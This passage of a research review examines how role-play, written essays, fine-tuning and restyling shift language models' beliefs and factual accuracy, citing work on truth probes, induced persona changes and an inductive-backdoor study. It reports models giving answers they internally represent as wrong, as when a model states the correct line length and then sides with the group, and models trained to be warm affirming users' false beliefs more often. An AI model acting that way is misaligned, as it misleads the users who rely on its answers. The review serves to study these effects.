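Sturgeon and colleagues got a different result when they had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. With a detailed prompt, Llama always answered questions about its name, era and occupation in character. The researchers then compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements the character would have rejected.

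The prompt made the probe score the first kind higher relative to the second for all 15 characters. But the difference was small, and the statements the character believed didn't move into the range of true ones. For example, Llama could speak fluently as Darwin while still representing the aether as false. Giving Llama up to 32 biographical questions and answers, without naming the character, had a weaker effect. Prompted models also rarely stood by the character's errors when challenged.

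Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues object in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that these statements appeared in the user's turn, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the statements in the model's turn, although the model still hadn't chosen the words.

To avoid this problem, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers written by three models, including the same versions of Llama and Gemma. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They then placed both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed just by detecting which prompt was used.

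Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed. To find out why, the researchers built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

- In one set, earlier examples and a scoring rule rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one.
- In another, the prompt gave the model a character with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't tell the model to express it.
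- In the last, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it.

Each earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true answers from false ones better than the earlier probes, even when the model was playing a character who denied the facts.

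They define the model's default belief as the view that the ordinary assistant consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. Their result suggests that information about this belief remains available while the model plays a part, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a model computed both the true and the false answer before giving the one that fitted the speaker.

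The set with Nora suggests another way to interpret the chakra result. Opposite day separates the truth from the answer Gemma is supposed to give, but not from what the speaker believes, because nobody believes the false answers. The improved factuality probe could still have been tracking the current speaker's beliefs. If so, the negative margin after the chakra conversation would show that Gemma represented its character's beliefs, and its default belief might have remained intact elsewhere in its activity. Running the new probe on the same conversation would help settle this.

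Part of the difference may also come from how clear it is in context that the assistant is pretending. A prompt to play Darwin, like a request for a story, makes it clear that the words aren't the assistant's own view, but the chakra conversation doesn't. If so, a leaflet that a user pastes in and labels as such should change a model's factual representations less than a conversation in which the assistant has gradually begun to talk like the leaflet's author.

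### Writing for and against Putin

Psychologists have studied a related effect in people for decades. When people agree to write an essay defending a view they oppose, they often move towards that view. The change is larger when they feel they had a choice, and may not occur otherwise. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them.

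In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with GPT-4o. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticising him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. According to the prompt, GPT-4o could choose which kind to write, but one kind would be more useful.

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't affect the next.

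They combined the ratings into a score with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The average was 1.04 after essays supporting Putin, −1.03 after essays against him and almost exactly zero after the control essays. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that, on the original scales, choosing the positive essay rather than the negative one raised the rating of Putin's leadership by 1.5 points and the rating of his impact on Russia by two. Replications with essays about the Chinese and Egyptian presidents gave similar results.

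In a second study of 900 conversations, the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice of essays in half of them and ordered it to write a particular essay in the other half.

| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating when offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, the apparent choice increased the shift by about a third in both directions. Claude 3.5 rated the essays' quality and how favourable they were to Putin, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result, so the increase wasn't simply due to better essays.

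Lehr and colleagues describe the shifts as far larger than those in people. The shifts are large in raw points, but the researchers' main measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups. One model answering the same questions repeatedly may vary less than a group of people with different politics, which would make d larger even if the average opinion moved by the same amount.

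### What the critics showed

The psychologists Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed this interpretation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study in three ways, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of the model. GPT-4o's ratings still moved toward the essay's position. They argue that any text in the context affects what a model writes next, and that explaining the result requires neither dissonance nor anything like a self.

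In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described a machine that mimics human dissonance, not a sentient one, and that new data invalidated the critics' evidence. They had also written in their original paper that the results don't imply consciousness or free will.

The critics are right about the main effect. If an essay the model only reads also shifts its ratings, the model doesn't need to write one for them to shift. The original data also support this, because the gap in ratings between essays for and against Putin was about three quarters as large when the model had no choice as when it had one. An essay of praise puts both favourable claims and a favourable tone in the context, and neither team separated their effects.

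But the critics didn't repeat the comparison between choice and orders, so their experiments can't explain the extra shift. Attributing it to the context doesn't explain why these particular words had this effect, since everything a model does in a conversation comes from the context. Steven Lehr similarly argued to the Harvard Gazette that favourable text in the context would explain some of the shift but not the difference that choice made.

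The inferred-author picture could explain the effect of choice without dissonance. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who was ordered to. If a model infers the assistant's character from its earlier turns, an essay written by choice is stronger evidence of that character's opinions. This resembles self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Lehr and colleagues discuss that theory as one account of the human effect.

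Researchers could test this by placing the same essay in the assistant's turn every time and changing only whether the assistant had volunteered to write it. They could also attribute the essay to a third person who either volunteered or followed orders. If the model's own opinion moved just as much with the third person, something other than the assistant's character would have to explain the change.

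GPT-4o may also have reproduced a result from its training data, since the effect is standard material in psychology courses. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this with a different classic experiment, in which people give an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. gpt-oss-120B went along with the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never when the prompt described an ordinary task. In some of the answers where it went along, it stated the correct length of a line and then gave the group's answer anyway.

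The two Llama models in the same test almost never conformed under either prompt, so the effect isn't general. Lehr and colleagues describe prompts that didn't name the dissonance experiment but whose wording closely followed the human studies. A version of the experiment with an unfamiliar task and a different way of offering a choice would be harder for a model to recognise.

### Do personas share a sense of what is good?

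In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found something between separate mechanisms for each character and a single set of values shared by all of them. Either extreme would make the dispute over role-play easier to settle.

They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let the models choose which to do. They used many such choices to score how much each model preferred each task. For each model, they then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activity as it finished reading a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

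The researchers trained this probe on the ordinary assistant and then applied it while Gemma played other characters, including an evil persona. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. A probe that only detected what the assistant likes should have scored about −0.15, the correlation between the two personas' preferences. The probe also scored harmless responses higher than harmful ones under the assistant persona, but lower under the evil persona. Scores from a comparable probe trained on another model's representation of the text didn't reverse, so the content of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the change.

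Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers pushed Gemma's activity towards the assistant's "preferred" direction while Gemma read one task, and away from that direction while it read the other. Across six personas, the strongest push changed the probability of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversation, pushing in the same direction made the evil persona more evil but didn't make the assistant evil.

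Gemma therefore seems to use partly the same internal scale in different roles, and the active role determines what ranks highly on it. The probe also gave true and false statements clearly different scores, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. If factuality works similarly, a direction that marks true statements when the model is the assistant might, when it plays a chakra enthusiast, mark the claims the enthusiast accepts. That would explain the reversals Lampinen and colleagues found, but Gilg and colleagues didn't test this idea.

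The sharing is only partial, since a correlation of 0.24 is weak and each probe worked best on the persona it came from. Steering had no similar effect in Qwen. A probe trained on Qwen's assistant also barely worked on a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. Personas may be more separate in larger models, or fine-tuning may change more than a prompt does.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that stayed the same across personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing all of them, but found no clear evidence of one. This makes it harder to say what the model "itself" believes, because the ordinary assistant is a persona too.

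### Role or belief?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading, in which a model that endorses chakras is like an actor. It produces the character's opinions for as long as the context calls for them, while its knowledge of the facts stays the same. The rapid reversals during the argument, the small effect of openly fictional stories and the success of the new probe all support this reading.

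The opposing view is that a state counts as a belief if it guides a system's answers and actions. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" partly in this sense, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed attributing beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Some models changed both their answers and their actions after reading political books. A model that gives bad advice about chakras can harm a user regardless of its internal state. For that reason, von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's default belief, even when it fits the role the assistant is playing.

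The two sides agree about much of the behaviour but disagree about whether the assistant's usual view has a special status. If that view remains intact and returns when the role ends, calling the temporary view a role is useful, because developers then know they could recover the original. If the usual view doesn't return, comparing the model to an actor explains very little.

Whether the shift persists is therefore a good test of belief, but the experiment has to keep the text in the context. Reading doesn't change the model's parameters, so only training can carry a belief from one conversation to the next. Opening a new chat removes both the text and the shift, whether the shift was a role or a belief.

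The evidence on persistence is mixed. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user announces an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier answers. The factuality margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover. The partial recovery supports the role-play reading. The remaining shift could be a lasting change, or a role that one turn didn't end. The critic is also a role, and the margin for general facts fell slightly while the model played it.

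GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted even though the researchers had explicitly told it to set the essay aside, which makes the shift harder to explain as a role that the model drops on request. However, a rating of a politician has no correct answer for the model to return to, and a single instruction may not change which character it infers from a whole essay.

A change in a model's answers to unrelated questions is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy about its own identity fell by 27 points, while its accuracy on general facts fell by only four. Playing a god would make a model give wrong answers about being a language model, whereas a changed belief about chakras would not. A role can therefore affect answers on any subject on which the character has an opinion.

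A better test would use a question whose answer depends on the claim but has nothing to do with the character, such as the earlier one about the sister who takes an hour to fall asleep. After a model has spent ten turns selling sollow root as the shopkeeper, a user could end the role-play and ask that question. If the model still answers half an hour, it is relying on the claim outside the role. If it doesn't, even when the user insists that the root works, the belief probably ended with the role-play.

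## What happens when a voice is trained into the model?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while reading a document does not. Experiments that train a voice into a model can therefore show whether voice and belief can be linked, but not what a single document in the context will do. Researchers also train on hundreds or thousands of examples, often several times over, which is closer to a many-shot prompt than to a user pasting in one leaflet.

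The training examples also must not express the belief being tested. A model trained on a shopkeeper's praise of herbal remedies would learn the shopkeeper's opinions directly, so its later enthusiasm for sollow root would not be evidence about the effect of voice. Few training sets avoid this problem completely.

### Reactions to a late bus

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, people's core beliefs about themselves shape what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. The researchers chose six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and that one is worthy, lovable or capable.

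For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, in answer to questions like "What went through your mind?" The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief. The researchers trained six versions of each of ten open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

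The models were tested on a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians, each with a question and six replies, one for each belief. The main analysis used 60 items on subjects not covered in the training questions: general self-descriptions, rules for living, ways of coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

The models didn't write any answers. The researchers scored each reply by its average log probability per token and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice:

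score = (1/n) Σ log p(tokenₜ | context, earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply. Dividing by n stops long replies from losing just because they are long. For example, a 12-token reply averaging −2.0 per token beats a 6-token reply averaging −2.3, although its total is lower (−24 against −13.8).

The researchers compared three accounts of what a model might learn from the training. The accounts predict different results for a model trained, for example, on the reactions of someone who feels incapable.

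| What the model learned | Expected change in its choices |
|---|---|
| Only the wording of the reactions | No consistent direction |
| A negative register | "Worthless", "unlovable" and "incapable" all rise together |
| The belief | "Incapable" rises most |

The results fit the belief account best. Before training, the models chose the trained belief on 16.7% of items, or one in six, across the six beliefs. Training raised that share by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. If the models had learned only a positive or negative tone, the trained belief should have made up a third of the choices with that tone, but it made up 46% to 52%. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians who sorted the replies without knowing the intended belief also confused these two most often.

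Register still explains part of the shift. In three models, the researchers separated the weight changes specific to one belief from those shared by all six beliefs or by the three with the same tone. The shared changes alone produced 36% to 47% of the full shift.

### Belief or similar text?

Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce the shift, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause. Another possible explanation is that a trained model favours replies that resemble its training text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the items whose correct reply most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, but even those whose correct reply least resembled it shifted by 15.

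Wu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the changes, with separate terms for the trained belief and for tone (general positivity or negativity). The belief term was 0.36, twice the tone term. It remained positive, at 0.51, when they controlled for how similar in meaning each reply was to the training text, although the margin of error was wide (0.25 to 0.78).

The same control gave a different result for prompts. When the researchers described the persona in an untrained model's prompt, the term for the belief was 0.28 before the control and 0.02 after it. Similarity to the text could therefore explain the whole belief-specific effect of the prompt on the questionnaire. This is the study's closest test of a document's effect, although the prompt described the model's own character rather than someone else's.

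However, the control may be too strict. One of its two measures is how closely a reply resembles the one that expresses the trained belief, which is almost the same as whether the reply expresses that belief. Prompts also reproduced the trained models' behaviour in 14 of 16 comparisons, so the prompts affected more than questionnaire answers.

Another check makes the training result less convincing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." The shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the original shift therefore came from the model being readier to produce certain sentences whatever the situation. That consistency could reflect a belief, as it might in a person with a low opinion of themselves, or only a learned preference for a certain kind of sentence.

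### Saying "I don't know"

The behavioural tests are better evidence because they used material unlike the training reactions. The researchers added the option "I don't know" to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites popular misconceptions. They then compared the "incapable" and "capable" versions of each model on the questions both had answered correctly without that option. The "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. In Qwen3 8B, the averages were 20.3% for the "incapable" version and 3.6% for the "capable" one.

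The two versions had about the same knowledge, since their accuracy without the extra option differed by at most 2.2 points. Copying a phrase is also an unlikely explanation, because "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 "incapable" training replies. But the ratio compares two trained models with opposite beliefs, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from one becoming hesitant and how much from the other becoming bold.

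As the researchers had also predicted, models trained to feel worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to feel worthy, by 7 to 15 points. Other predictions failed. Training on "unlovable" had no clear behavioural effect of its own, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions in a negotiation more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

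These results show that training on some expressions of a belief can produce others, and can change whether a model shares what it knows. They don't show that a voice brings a belief with it, because the six sets of reactions came from the same kind of speaker in the same situations and differed mainly in belief. Training on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to guess produced a shift of 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half. But a reader could still guess the belief from some of the harder sentences.

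### Does it help to attribute the words to someone else?

In a summary, "the makers say" attributes a claim to the makers. Wu and colleagues tested whether a similar label protects a model during training. They presented the same sentences as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a man called Sam, as entries in the model's own record of its thoughts, and as examples on a therapy worksheet.

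| Presentation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 points | 19.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points | 15.6 points | 15.4 points |
| The model's thought record | 13.8 points | 12.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Therapy worksheet | 11.2 points | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam reduced the shift by a quarter in Llama and by slightly less in the other two models. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about him slightly more than about themselves, while models trained on their own replies did the reverse.

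Attributing the text to Sam didn't confine the belief to Sam, though. Even the worksheet produced 51% to 61% of the shift that the model's own replies did. Judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training text, changed about as much as those about Sam or the model itself. The label may offer limited protection because training still requires the model to predict Sam's words, whereas a model that reads a labelled leaflet in its context doesn't have to learn to write it.

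The thought record used "I" and still had less effect than the report about Sam, so grammatical person doesn't explain the differences. Wu and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies. Training on such replies also most resembles the questionnaire, which presents a situation and a question and scores first-person replies, so part of the advantage may come from the matching format.

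*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests another explanation. In its experiments, a trained behaviour spread less when the training context was further from the model's default persona. A worksheet might be further from that persona than an ordinary reply, but the experiments varied the system prompt, not the attribution.

The belief survived a change of role. Throughout training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers replaced this with a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift remained. A developer who trains a character for a companion app can't assume that the character's beliefs will disappear when the model returns to the assistant role.

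### Training a model to be warm

A better test of voice would change the style of the training replies but keep their content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

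They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers and had GPT-4o mark the replies.

| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation (promoting conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, on tests where the original models had made errors 4% to 35% of the time. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimate to 7.0 points.

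The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 percentage points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness, even without suggesting a wrong answer.

To check whether any fine-tuning would do this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, included this control only for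 Qwen and Llama 70B. The later version added GPT-4o, but the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one, so training may have changed it less.

The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. Their warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and an informal register. A phrase such as "you're right to feel that way" can teach a model to side with the user even if it leaves every fact in a reply unchanged. Siding with the user is closer to a stance than to a tone, and it could explain much of the agreement with false beliefs.

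Warmth also probably didn't change what the models treated as true. Most of them did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A warm model may still contain the information that Paris is the capital of France but be less likely to correct a sad user. This can't explain every error, because the error rate also rose when users expressed neither an emotion nor a belief.

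### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the conversations themselves caused most of the decline. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows their average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

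| Model | Before training | After the original replies | After the warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and considerably more in DeepSeek, so most of the lost accuracy in these models evidently didn't require a warm voice. This control also avoids a possible bias in the cold one, since training a model to be direct might improve its accuracy and make warmth look more harmful than it is.

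The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and small models may forget more during training than the larger ones in the cold control. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests, where a warm manner is less able to affect the answer than in a free reply.

Their data can't show whether warmth makes models agree with users more often. The three models already agreed with the user in 94% to 96% of test cases before training, which left little room for an increase.

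One of their results suggests that warmth can lower accuracy even without fine-tuning. When they prompted GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the test looked for an exact match and a chatty answer might not match. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of all the prompts they tried, so a model can apparently use a warm voice on some subjects and not others.

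Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples from tasks like those in the tests. When all the replies in these examples were warm, accuracy on the three knowledge tests hardly changed. But they didn't train a version on the same examples in their original tone, so practice on similar questions could have hidden a loss from warmth.

Warmth reduced honesty in this experiment, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states at other times. The lower scores suggest that the warm models were saying things they didn't otherwise endorse, not that they had come to believe them. The evidence is mixed, though, because in the experiment with 15,870 conversations, all three warm models scored higher on honesty than those trained on the original replies.

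### Old names for birds

Hints of opinion are much harder to rule out in warm replies, which contain whole sentences, than in the names of birds. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer requests for the name of a bird species. The answers were 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* that are no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager", according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

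After this training, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona. The researchers asked it questions unrelated to birds, on topics including gender roles, military technology, disease and immigration. The answer that the United States has 38 states comes from this experiment, and Marks and colleagues explain it by the model's inference about who is speaking.

"Arctic Yager" contains no opinion on immigration or the number of states, so the model can't have copied its views on those subjects from the training answers. This makes the experiment the clearest case of a model picking up unrelated opinions from vocabulary. But word choice is only one part of a voice, and two-word answers have almost no tone or sentence structure. The names also hint at the date, because answering a present-day question with an obsolete name suggests that the name is current, and therefore that the date is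 much earlier.

The model doesn't seem to have inferred that date precisely. The United States had 26 states in 1838, when Audubon finished publishing the book, and didn't reach 38 until 1876. The answer fits a general idea of a nineteenth-century speaker better than it fits the book the names came from. It is harder to say whether this is a belief or a part the model plays. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result both as a persona and as a belief that the model is in the nineteenth century.

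The effect also did not generalize well across models. Clarke and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3 8B. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 examples with obsolete names and nothing else, at most 10% of the answers showed the persona. Even that figure may be too high, because they found that the model judging the answers was lenient. Smaller models may not know the names well enough to associate them with a period, or they may learn to use old bird names without changing anything else.

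*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cites work by Benjamin Breen showing that even pretraining on much more nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent historical viewpoint. GPT-4.1 may have needed only 208 names because it had already learned, largely from modern writing, what a nineteenth-century person is supposed to sound like and believe.

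## Can a model write in a voice and leave out the beliefs?

Models can often change an answer's voice and keep most of its facts, especially if they write the answer plainly first and then restyle it. It is harder to keep the voice from changing what the answer emphasises and how certain it sounds. Prompts that ask for balance have had little measurable effect.

### Political personas in an encyclopedia

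In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, with no documents in the context. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 three personas. The neutral persona was told to write in an evidence-based register, the left-leaning one to highlight inequality and marginalised perspectives, and the conservative one to emphasise stability, heritage and established institutions. The models wrote about 27,000 articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the US civil rights movement and ancient Babylon.

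The researchers then compared articles on the same subject by counting words from fixed lists. Of 648 comparisons, 37 showed a clear difference between personas. On Dutch colonisation, left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than conservative ones. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size, because the published averages across all the sampled articles show a much smaller gap, 3.5 against 2.1.

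The personas also changed which people and institutions the articles named. On civil rights, left-leaning articles mentioned Malcolm X, Bayard Rustin and Fannie Lou Hamer more often, while conservative articles mentioned Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress more often. In a follow-up on quantum physics, only one comparison showed a clear difference, so the personas mattered most on topics where their views would differ.

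To measure accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski had another model check up to ten claims per article against Wikipedia. Precision, the share of supported claims among those either supported or contradicted, never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points between personas for the same model and topic. The researchers conclude that a persona changes an article's content but not its accuracy.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because precision excludes claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. In DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, these made up 20.0% of the claims under the conservative persona and 33.5% under the neutral one. Wikipedia confirmed about 79% of the conservative persona's claims but only 64% of the neutral one's, although precision was above 95% for both. Unconfirmed claims may still be true, and differences in subject may explain part of the gap, because the persona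 also influenced which articles the model went on to write. Still, the political personas did not do worst here.

The check also left out opinions, so an article that praised Dutch rule as a civilising force could score 100% if its dates and names were right.

The personas specified what to emphasise more than how to sound, so the experiment mainly separates slant from factual accuracy and provides less evidence about voice. The articles used function words at almost the same rates under every persona, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98, but "the" and "of" are so common in English that almost any two articles would score highly. The researchers also didn't ask the models for their own opinion of colonialism.

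The two models introduced slant at different stages of writing. GPT-5 mini planned a nearly new article for each persona, and only 2% to 6% of the section headings for a subject appeared in both versions. Llama reused 77% to 98% of its headings, so its personas differed mostly in what it wrote under them. Settling the outline before choosing a voice would probably reduce the slant more for a model like GPT-5 mini.

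### Writing in a style or restyling afterwards

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) directly tested the order of the steps. Their software rewrites chat data in more varied voices, mostly on the user's side. They also defined 12 styles for the assistant, such as a knowledgeable friend with light humour or an expert who answers first and adds no pleasantries. Each style had safeguards, including rules to keep every fact the answer needs and never to agree with an incorrect premise.

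In one experiment with 604 conversations, a model either wrote a new reply in an assigned style or restyled a finished reply. Another model judged whether each result had adopted the style and whether its content matched a reference reply, which the first model had written without an assigned style.

| How the model produced the reply | Adopted the style | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|
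| New reply with no assigned style | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| New reply written in the style | 75.7% | 37.6% |
| Finished reply, restyled | 67.1% | 96.9% |

Most of the gap between 37.6% and 96.9% has nothing to do with style. A model that answers the same question again, with no style to adopt, matches the reference only 44.6% of the time. Writing in a style lowers the match rate by another 7 points. An answer whose content differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, since two good answers can use different examples.

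In a larger test on 1,000 conversations, adding a style reduced the content match more. New replies matched the original content 42.4% of the time without a style and 25.4% with one. Restyled replies matched 93.0% of the time, but only 57.5% of them adopted the style, compared with 79.5% of new replies written with a style.

Part of that shortfall came from a safety check. The software rejected any rewrite that lost protected text, so it kept the original reply on 35% of turns. If those unchanged replies fit the style as often as the source replies did (17.4%), the successful rewrites adopted it about (57.5 − 0.35 × 17.4) / 0.65 = 79% of the time. Successful restyling would then be as good at adopting the voice as writing in the style from the start. The same correction lowers the content score for successful rewrites to about 89%, because an unchanged reply always matches itself. This estimate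 is rough because the researchers scored content only on the first reply of each conversation.

A judge that looks for the same content may also miss changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone often causes such changes. Doan and colleagues made certainty one of the eight features that define a style, so restyling can deliberately make an answer more confident.

The choice of model matters too. In a separate test on users' messages, Ministral 3 14B adopted the requested voice most often, in about 96% of its rewrites, but preserved the user's request least often, in only 38%. Gemma 4 31B preserved it in 77%. This pattern may not hold for assistants' replies.

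Adding a style can also make a model neglect other instructions. Doan and colleagues used 200 conversations in which the system prompt set a rule that a program could check, such as a three-sentence limit. Models followed the rule 86% of the time without a style and 58% of the time with one. Placing the rule last and stating that it overrode the style raised compliance only to 66%. Models might also neglect an instruction to attribute every claim, although attribution conflicts less directly with a cheerful voice than a length limit does with a chatty one.

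### Asking for balance

Many users would tell the model to be balanced. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, tested that instruction with 100 sets of web passages from Wan and colleagues' collection, each set containing passages that disagreed about a contested question. Three models wrote a three-paragraph report from each set. The basic prompt didn't mention disagreement. The balanced prompt asked the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge potential conflicts. The detailed prompt also told it to attribute information and to avoid definitive statements unless the sources agreed.

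The researchers split each report into individual claims and counted a claim as conflicted if at least one passage supported it and another contradicted it. A lower share of conflicted claims is better, since it should mean that fewer of the report's claims take one side of a dispute.

| Model | Basic prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
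| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The best improvement was under 2 points, and the detailed prompt made Qwen's reports worse. With only 100 reports per prompt, differences of this size could easily be noise.

The score may also penalise good attribution. Suppose one passage says sollow root works and another says it doesn't. "The makers say it works, but doctors disagree" fits both passages if the checker treats it as a single claim. If the checker splits it into "the makers say it works" and "doctors disagree", each half agrees with only one passage, so both count as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why more detailed instructions didn't help. Their prompts also combined hedging, attribution and naming disagreements, so we can't tell from these results which of the three helps, if any.

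Pointing out specific conflicts between a model's answer and its sources worked better than only encouraging careful use of the evidence. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with ten web pages for each question. Each model then checked its answer against the pages, received a report of any conflicts and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the first answer and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with the prompt that only encouraged careful use.

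On questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 correct answers to wrong ones. In one failure the researchers describe, the model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too.

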